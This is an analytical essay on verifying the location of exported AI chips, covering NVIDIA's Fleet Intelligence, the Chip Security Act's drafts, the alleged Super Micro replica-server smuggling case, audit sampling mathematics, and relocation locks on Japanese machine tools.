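NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as software customers could choose to install. As the company described it that December, a program on the customer's servers sends readings to an online dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. The readings cover power use, workload, memory traffic, temperature, errors and software versions, which help the owner of a large data centre run it well. The program can read these values but cannot change how the chip behaves.

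The location feature appears to be the tool that The Standard described, which times a chip's replies to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's announcement gives no accuracy figure or number of servers. It also doesn't specify whether the chip signs each timed reply with its own key, which would guard against another device answering in its place.

The records appear to reach BIS through the customer. NVIDIA presents the tool as helping customers with BIS audits, which suggests that officials see the data only during audits and have no live feed. NVIDIA presumably also holds a copy, since it runs the dashboard and the servers that do the timing.

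A customer can remove optional software after installing it. Removing it would now break NVIDIA's terms for a neocloud outside the United States, but NVIDIA named no penalty when it set out the requirement. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to any firm that does this. That would hurt the firm in Johor if it hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but a shell company set up to divert a single shipment would lose nothing.

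Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to NVIDIA, and the number is growing. Some individual data centres now hold more than that. The new requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities and ordinary companies, although NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress. Bloomberg sees the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

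### Huang's testimony

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged that NVIDIA's advanced chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

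In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presents Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. He says he has come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government need to work together. He also says he believes NVIDIA never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, or would divert them, to China.

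That last statement concerns what NVIDIA believed at the time of each sale, and a chip can change hands several times after that. The senators pressed Huang on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips. He answered that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent press reports had raised further questions, and that NVIDIA was still investigating. With a reliable location record for Megaspeed's chips, NVIDIA could have offered evidence about whether they had been diverted.

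### Which checks would count under the Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors from both parties. In the original text, which the House Select Committee on China published, a "chip security mechanism" is any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. That definition came with no examples. A redraft of July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), added a list, and later versions keep it with small changes:

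- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips;
- timing checks against a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, finds good enough.

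Later versions call the certifications "attestations". These are statements by a company, unrelated to the signed hardware reports used in remote attestation. A company may give one only if the Secretary accepts that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor could probably use this route for its own machines, but a Malaysian reseller probably could not.

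The methods differ greatly as evidence. A timing check can run every day and depends on physics as well as on the owner's honesty. An audit is more direct, because an inspector can read serial numbers, but it covers only the day of the visit and the machines the inspector is shown. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial in favour of the bill, reports that smugglers in one case allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse. A certification measures nothing and helps mainly by making a false statement punishable, which deters a large American company with much to lose.

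In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The Act's wording would still allow the Secretary to order surprise visits, but would not require them.

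The Act also would not require the Secretary to choose timing checks. The newest of these texts, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), lets the Secretary set different methods for different regions and parties. BIS could demand timing checks from the Johor firm and accept a yearly certification from a nearby American competitor. This is partly reasonable, since the risk of diversion differs between them, but the Act could then take full effect without anyone measuring where most exported chips are.

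The official cost estimate suggests that industry would do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These staff would write regulations and reports to Congress, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. The $12 million covers their pay but not landmark servers, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to cost at least $2.5 million a year.

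### What the check has to show, and who hears of a failure

The required checks and the duty to report have changed between versions of the bill. The March 2026 entries below are based on passages that Rehman quotes or describes from the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed.

| | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as this fits the Secretary's earlier recommendations |
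| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering | The same |
| Is the reporting duty compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No, the final rule "may include" it |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Stronger checks later, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Secretary "shall" require them | Secretary "may" require them | Secretary "may" require them |

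The change in the first row would matter if the Johor firm moved its chips to Bangkok without permission. Under the July 2025 draft, a firm with a licence would have to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application. The June 2026 amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Secretary names. Thailand is not under such an embargo. A check that showed only that the chips were outside China would satisfy the amendment, even though the move might break the licence. Such a check is also easier to run because it needs far fewer landmarks.

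The change in the trigger has the opposite effect. If the Johor chips stop responding, the firm has no credible information that anything is wrong, and the July 2025 draft would arguably let it stay silent. The March 2026 text requires a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. The firm would therefore have to tell BIS about a chip whose location is unknown, including one whose owner has unplugged the cable. The June amendment puts that protection in doubt by letting the Secretary leave out the duty to report.

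Someone also has to be responsible for making the report. The July 2025 draft gave this duty to the export licence holder, who may know little about a chip after two resales. The June amendment tells the Secretary to ask for public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and verifying its location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

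The May 2025 version of the bill gave the Secretary 180 days after enactment to require the first checks, and the later ones allow a year. Under the June amendment, the Secretary would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, then propose regulations within 270 days. Rehman points out that stronger checks could take about four years, because the study that would recommend them is due two years after enactment and the Secretary then has up to two more years to act.

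### Kill switches and back doors

A kill switch lets someone disable a device by remote command, and a back door is a hidden way past its security. Geofencing makes what a device can do depend on its location, so a geofenced chip enforces a location-contingent rule on itself. A location report is none of these, but people often argue about all four together.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objection in an August 2025 blog post, writing that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that a permanent way to disable a chip from outside would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to look for in equipment that hospitals and banks use, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers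 soon found flaws. Reber accepted features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

Fleet Intelligence fitted that distinction well when it was optional. It fits less well now that NVIDIA's terms require non-US neoclouds to use it. According to its published description, the software still gives NVIDIA no way to disable a chip, so the objection to kill switches does not apply. But part of Reber's argument was that customers could choose whether to use the software, and non-US neoclouds no longer have that choice.

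The bill's sponsors addressed the objection with a clause in the July 2025 draft, under which nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermines its cybersecurity. The clause also appears in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a cleaner version of the bill offered in August 2025, and in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment.

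The July redraft of the bill came closer to what NVIDIA fears. Its marked-up text includes a duty to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. Neither item is in the August version.

Two small changes in the June 2026 text give the Secretary more discretion. The clause now covers only mechanisms that "meaningfully" undermine cybersecurity. Any new software that signs messages and contacts an outside server adds some risk, so the old wording might have given opponents grounds to challenge almost any timing check. The earlier versions also said that the Act did not mandate a "hardware-based" location check, whereas the June version rules out only a mandate for physical changes to hardware. A check that uses the private key already on the chip would fit the new wording better.

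Even so, the clause is weaker than a ban. It means the Act can't be read to compel the Secretary to require a kill switch. Another provision leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged, and the later studies must consider methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. A future Secretary who wanted to require geofencing would probably have to find the authority elsewhere, but this clause alone would not determine whether the Secretary could do so.

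Supporters also argue that exporters could benefit. The findings in the 2025 versions state that such checks could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the H100 prototype and with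 NVIDIA's decision to build such a tool.

Customers also worry that readings of workload and power use can reveal how busy a cloud company is, which a competitor would like to know, and that a government register of end users would show who rents or owns computing power. Some countries restrict the export of data, and the June amendment requires the Secretary to work out how the rules would apply there. A firm whose checks fail because of a bad network connection could be investigated. The allowance for repairs reduces that risk, though the amendment leaves its length to the final rule.

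China's government has treated location checks and back doors as one problem. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. A year later, as three export-control measures moved towards the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

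The core of China's security concern is reasonable. The Act would cover exports to any foreign country, so it would presumably apply to chips that China buys legally. A Chinese buyer can inspect software running on its own servers, particularly if the source code is public, but would find it much harder to inspect the chip's firmware. NVIDIA also decides which firmware counts as genuine. An update could in principle turn software that reports a location into software that acts on it, and a clause in an American statute is unlikely to reassure Beijing that this won't happen.

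### The bill's progress to 5 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not end up with the Chinese military.

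Since then the bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's amendment of 28 June was written for this kind of package, and in mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version.

On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills. These are probably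 the same three as in November.

The Act is not law as of 5 December. Bloomberg expected the text of the defence package within days, and whether the reporting duty is compulsory will depend on the final wording.

### Evidence of place from a chip that keeps running

Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Act puts a location rule inside the chip, so whether the rule is fixed depends on contracts and law. NVIDIA can change its terms of sale when it likes. Under the June amendment, the Secretary could waive the Act's requirements on finding, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The official in Washington may be content with this arrangement because the US government controls the waiver, but another government would have less reason to rely on it.

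A signed and timed reply is good evidence that a chip is outside China, provided that nobody has copied its key. CSET considers timing checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust feasible approach. In the same report, CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and this modest claim seems right. In the inequality from the start, location checks raise *p*, the chance of detection, and add the cost of faking an answer to *C*.

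The record is the weakest part. Fleet Intelligence can report only on chips their owners have enrolled, but BIS would learn most from the chips that are missing. A full register would reveal them, but every version in the table leaves the register to the Secretary's discretion. Rehman wants it to be mandatory, partly because a future AI treaty could use it. Malaysia's trade ministry, which has asked Washington for the names of chip customers, would benefit from a register only if BIS shared it.

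NVIDIA runs the timing servers, but it also sells the chips and so has an interest in finding that its customers are honest. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers instead, to avoid this conflict. The Senate hearing lent some support to this recommendation. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Scott asked in his opening statement whether such companies could be trusted with the technology "without perpetual oversight".

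An accurate report from Shenzhen would give BIS a lead but would not stop the chips. But the owner can keep the chips in Johor and rent them over the internet to a developer in Shenzhen. Scott complained that Chinese developers were renting chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Every location check would then correctly place the chips in Johor, and BIS would have to rely on its separate remote-access rules, which require it to know who the cloud company's customers are.

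## The Super Micro case and how auditors check chips on site

The Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce accept periodic audits at the owner's site instead of timing checks. Prosecutors in New York allege that in 2025 a smuggling ring tried to pass such audits by stocking warehouses with fake servers. The indictment became public on 19 March 2026, a week before a House committee approved the Act, and gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

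### What the indictment alleges

The indictment charges three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, an American server maker, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, supposedly for its own use. The servers went to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

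Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

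For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the group allegedly set out non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of replicas during the scheme. A newspaper passage reprinted in Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes messages about bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, with meals and a shuttle bus. Liaw's team then photographed the replicas for one of Super Micro's auditors, who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

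Some of the replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases. Before the visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald note that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

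Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). On 8 December, prosecutors announced a revised indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant and alleges that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Senators had questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, five days earlier. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

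If the allegations are true, the workaround was very cheap. In the inequality *G* > *C* + *pF*, the gain *G* came from hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while the cost *C* covered only some replicas, a crew and a bus. The penalty *F* was serious, since the export charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison, but the chance of being caught, *p*, was low as long as the auditors looked only at labels, because a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove which machine the sticker is attached to.

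### What each kind of audit tests

Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways of auditing chips that do not depend on signal timing.

| Method | What the auditor examines | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The paper trail from manufacturer to data centre | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | The chips and their serial numbers | High | Established | Invasive |
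| Remote video inspection | A live feed, mainly from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Live video from a camera that staff carry | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | A chip that the owner must send in | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

In a document check, the auditor picks some chips at random and follows each through the records. The licence, invoice and end-use statement should agree with one another and with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged and companies can hide behind obscure ownership. The check can also miss smuggling when the documents are accurate. In the Super Micro case the servers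 did go to Southeast Asia, so a shipping record that ended at Company-1's warehouse could have been correct without showing that the servers left again.

In an on-site inspection, inspectors count the chips currently in the building and compare the count, and the serial numbers of a random sample, with what the owner has reported to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald draw three precautions from the indictment. The company should send in the names and credentials of its representatives beforehand, so that inspectors can check them at the door. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. The "high" rating presumably depends on inspectors doing all this, because an inspector who only read serial numbers would accept a good replica.

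Remote video costs less than a visit and can run all the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already monitors nuclear material with cameras whose housings show signs of tampering. The main new danger is a fake feed that AI generates in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera sign its footage with a key held in its hardware, and that every camera be in view of another. They also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so a forger would have to fool several systems at once. The IAEA's cameras are not on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial camera they suggest records its location or the time.

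A camera's signature shows which camera took the footage, but a replica server still looks real when a genuine camera films it. Fixed cameras are better at catching people removing the real machines or a staging crew arriving, but someone outside the firm has to see the footage. Cameras recorded Sun and the broker at work before the inspection.

In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor may ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code. These requests make a prerecorded video useless and a synthetic feed harder to produce. The method suits buildings where nobody can install fixed cameras, but the auditor can't touch anything or see outside the frame.

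In a return request, instead of inspecting chips on site, BIS picks a serial number at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A room of well-kept machines doesn't help a smuggler unless it contains the requested chip. Staff there still have to recognise a replica, or a different chip carrying the requested serial number.

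The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it is a much looser limit than the speed of light. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes a few hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative buyer might get one chip back in two days. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as DHL, whose records would show where it collected the parcel, but a smuggler could bring the chip to Johor first and hand it over there. Doing this for a dozen chips at once without customs noticing would be much harder.

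### How many chips to check

Suppose the firm in Johor has a licence for 2,000 chips and has secretly sold 100 of them, so that the missing share *f* is 5%. An auditor picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. The chance that any one pick is a chip still in the building is 1 − *f*, or 95%. The chance that all *n* picks are still there is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

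1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *n* = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The true chance is slightly higher because the auditor never picks the same chip twice. Fifty-nine checks would work almost as well for 200,000 chips as for 2,000 if the same share were missing.

All this assumes that the auditor notices when a chip is missing. If the firm has put a replica in each empty place, the auditor must pick a replica and also recognise it. Let *q* be the chance of recognising one. The formula becomes

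1 − (1 − *qf*)ⁿ.

If the auditor recognises one replica in ten, then *qf* is 0.5%, and 59 checks have only a 26% chance of exposing the firm.

| Chips checked | Every replica recognised | One replica in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 26% |
| 598 | almost 100% | 95% |

An auditor would have to check about 598 chips, ten times as many, to get back to a 95% chance of detection. Even that is probably too few, because the formula treats each replica as an independent chance of detection. If one workshop made all the replicas, an auditor fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. In the extreme case, one auditor in ten can spot this kind of replica and the others never can. The chance of detection with 59 checks is then a tenth of 95%, or just under 10%, and more checks can't raise it above 10%.

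Improving the test makes more sense. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then asking the powered-on chip for a signed reply, as in remote attestation. A replica has no working chip, and so no private key, which means it cannot produce a valid signature however good its stickers are. This brings *q* back close to 1, and 59 checks again give about a 95% chance of detection. The signature also identifies the individual chip, so the firm cannot move one genuine chip from rack to rack and have it counted several times.

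The auditor should unplug the server from every outside network before the test. Otherwise, a replica with a small computer inside could pass the nonce over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen and return that chip's signature. The test also takes longer than reading a label, and servers stored in boxes, as Company-1's supposedly were, need somewhere with power and cooling. An owner could use this as an excuse to avoid the test, so the auditor should count a chip that nobody can switch on as unverified, just as a location-contingent rule needs a value for "location unknown".

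The timing checks also cannot test boxed servers, so a physical audit is one of the few ways to catch a scheme like the one prosecutors describe.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would be a small burden, because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year, which would be nine a year for the Johor firm. BIS could also lend the firm a chip while the original is away. But 59 requests to one firm would equal more than six years of ordinary replacements. Five requests would be a much smaller burden, but would have only a 23% chance of exposing a firm that has sold 5% of its chips.

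Return requests are more useful when a firm has diverted most of its chips. If it has sold 90% of them, two requests have a 99% chance of including at least one chip it no longer has. The indictment describes diversion on something like this scale, so a handful of requests for particular chips might have caused Company-1 serious trouble, as long as the staff receiving them could tell a chip from a replica.

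### The list behind the sample

A random sample can reveal a missing chip only if that chip is on the list being sampled. Suppose the Johor firm draws up the list itself and leaves out the 100 chips it has sold. The auditor then picks from 1,900 chips that are all in the building. The missing share of the list is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero, even if the auditor tests all 1,900 chips and finds every signature valid.

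The list therefore has to come from somebody else. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these record what exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer has now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though data centres that hold a special BIS authorisation called Data Center Validated End User must keep them and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. Besides supplying the sample, it could reveal inconsistencies between reports, such as two firms claiming the same chip. They would also like it to cover resales between foreign companies, but concede that this needs help from resellers and governments that may not give it. Each unreported resale makes the registry less accurate, which helps smugglers. The registry should also hold each chip's public key next to its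 serial number. Otherwise a valid signature would show that the chip is genuine, but not that it is the one the auditor asked for.

An inspector without a full list of serial numbers can still tell that something is wrong if a firm has bought thousands of servers and its only building has room for a few hundred.

### Who could do the auditing

BIS has the authority to inspect but not the staff to do it often. Avellar and Grunewald blame a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and think that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. They would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports and cases where a cheaper check has found something odd. Return requests would save BIS the travel, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and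 Malaysia.

Exporters could do more of the checking themselves, as NVIDIA does when it inspects customers' sites after shipment. They know their products and should be good at spotting a replica. But they also profit from the sales, which is the same problem as with NVIDIA's timing servers. Super Micro's compliance team apparently did its job up to a point, but the people accused of undoing its work included a board member.

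The remaining candidate is an independent auditor accredited by BIS, much as financial regulators license accountants. No such scheme exists for chip exports, although IAPS has published a proposal for one. Accreditation would allow more audits without a matching increase in government staff. The "friendly" auditor in the indictment shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. If the firm in Johor can choose, it will prefer one who finds nothing, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and withdrawing accreditation from any who miss obvious fakes. A government that doesn't trust BIS would still have little reason to accept these auditors' evidence, unless it could accredit auditors of its own.

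### The lesson from Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with incomplete lists. In the 1980s the IAEA's inspections focused on particular facilities and followed a fairly mechanical routine, and the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame this approach for the failure. The IAEA later adopted what it calls the state-level approach, in which inspectors start from a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and tailor their checks to it.

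Avellar and Grunewald conclude that chip inspections should likewise be part of a wider system that looks for evasion, rather than only confirming what owners declare. They would start with continuous timing checks, corroborate them with video, and visit sites where something looks wrong. This seems right, although most of these checks still begin with chips that somebody has declared. To find undeclared chips, an auditor has to ask whether a buyer's orders make sense given its customers, floor space and electricity supply. Somebody evidently expected such questions about Company-1, because the false leases were made to answer them. Calling the data centres named in the leases might have exposed the scheme before anyone had to inspect a server.

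## Machine tools that stop working when moved

The checks on AI chips described so far can expose a diversion, but a diverted chip keeps working. Some Japanese machine tools have had a stricter safeguard since 2001. After a move, they will not run until the manufacturer issues a new code.

A computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal to exact dimensions by following a file of instructions. Factories use them to make car parts, but a weapons programme needs the same precision. In *Machine Tools as WMDs*, Bruce Vernyi, editor of the trade magazine American Machinist, gives the example of a bomb's uranium core. Governments license the first export of an advanced machine but have much less control over what its owner does later. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, Vernyi imagines a dealer offering a factory owner in Eastern Europe 25% more than the price of a new machine,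 no questions asked, on behalf of a client in Iran.

If the machine cost $400,000, the owner would make $100,000. But a client who knows that the machine won't work when it arrives has no reason to pay a premium, unless someone can get it running without the manufacturer. The lock adds the price of that work to *C* in the inequality *G* > *C* + *pF*.

### From the move to the new code

The part that stops the machine is called a relocation detector. It uses a motion sensor, a satellite receiver or both. Details differ between makers, but the whole procedure goes roughly like this:

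1. Before installation, the maker's export-control staff register the satellite coordinates of the site and the name of the employee who will go there.
2. That employee takes a second reading on site. If the two match, the machine can start work.
3. If someone later moves the machine, the detector trips and the machine will not restart.
4. The owner asks the maker for a code. Under Japanese rules for some exports, the maker must first get the agreement of the exporter, which may be a separate trading company.
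5. The maker checks the new site.
6. The maker issues a code that works only for this move.

The first two steps come from DMG Mori's *Export Control*, in which the German-Japanese manufacturer describes its own practice. The single-use code comes from the system designed by Mazak, another large Japanese maker. It serves the same purpose as a nonce, because an owner could not reuse a code kept from an earlier move.

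Under this simple location rule, the machine may run only where the maker last approved it. A motion sensor can enforce the rule without measuring location, because every move counts as a move to an unknown place. That suits factories, where satellite reception is often poor. It also means that harmless events stop production. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA)'s current notice to owners, *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), reproduces the usual warning plaque, according to which a strong enough vibration will also stop the machine.

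The maker therefore needs the true location only when it issues a code, and makers differ in how they establish it. DMG Mori sends an employee. Under a procedure revised in late 2025, the American maker Haas lets customers do the check with a phone app after a "Machine Moved" alarm. The customer enters the serial number and a code from the local Haas dealer, then photographs the front of the building, the machine and the serial-number plate. Haas reviews the submission, usually within one business day, before releasing an unlock code.

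Checking by app is much cheaper than a visit, but the evidence is weaker. The app locates the phone, and only the photographs connect the phone to the machine. Anyone with an account can submit them, even if the machine is not registered to that account. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to fake the same kind of evidence as a picture of a serial-number plate. Once Haas has approved a location, it can provide another code that switches the motion sensor off for five days, presumably so that owners can rearrange a workshop. Five days is long enough to fly a machine to another country. Haas does not explain what, if anything, the machine checks when the sensor comes back on.

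An owner could also attack the detector itself. A commenter on Moody's Techdirt article *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* thought it would be quicker to remove the control system and build a new one, though this might mean replacing sensors and motors too. That would deter a small dealer more than a state weapons programme.

### How the lock became part of export licensing

Marubeni Citizen-Cincom, which sells Citizen's lathes, fitted detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007, according to Vernyi. Mazak began fitting detectors to every new machine around the start of 2008, as American Machinist reported in *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. DMG Mori now states that it equips all its machines with satellite-based detectors. In August 2024 it told a human-rights organisation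 that it was still "expanding the installation" of devices against unauthorised relocation, so coverage may have been incomplete until recently.

These firms went beyond what the law required, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) then began to reward use of the lock. Foreign buyers of controlled machines normally pledge to get the exporter's consent before they move, resell or re-export them. A METI notice relaxed this pledge from November 2009 for some machines with a detector. *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on prior consent, replaced the 2009 notice in October 2010. The owner of such a machine may move it within the same country without the exporter's prior consent if its ownership and the right to use it stay the same.

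In exchange, the manufacturer must guarantee that the detector will reliably disable the machine if it leaves its original floor, even for another floor of the same building. The manufacturer must also keep control of the code and get the exporter's agreement before releasing it. The exporter promises to check then whether the user has broken a further pledge. The exporter's consent therefore comes after the move, when the owner needs it to get the machine working, instead of before, when the owner could easily forget or ignore a promise to ask. METI relies on the manufacturer's own guarantee, and the notice sets no standard for how well the detector must resist removal.

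In March 2014 METI made detectors compulsory for some stock sales, in which a dealer abroad holds machines before it has found a buyer. Dealers kept breaking their pledges, according to *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter to METI from CISTEC, a Japanese industry body for export controls. CISTEC accepted the requirement for China and India, where it had made stock sales possible, but wanted METI to drop it for seven other places, including Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. Some of its members reported that a detector would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on price. Others had no local staff they could allow to enter the code, so they had to fly an engineer out from Japan. CISTEC argued that METI should punish only the dealers who broke their pledges.

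The rewards for fitting detectors have since grown. METI's slides on licensing reform, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（規制の合理化・適正化）* (2025), describe extending a bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once, to detector-equipped machine tools for certain countries. Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope for a similar exchange, in which exporters accept location checks in return for faster shipments.

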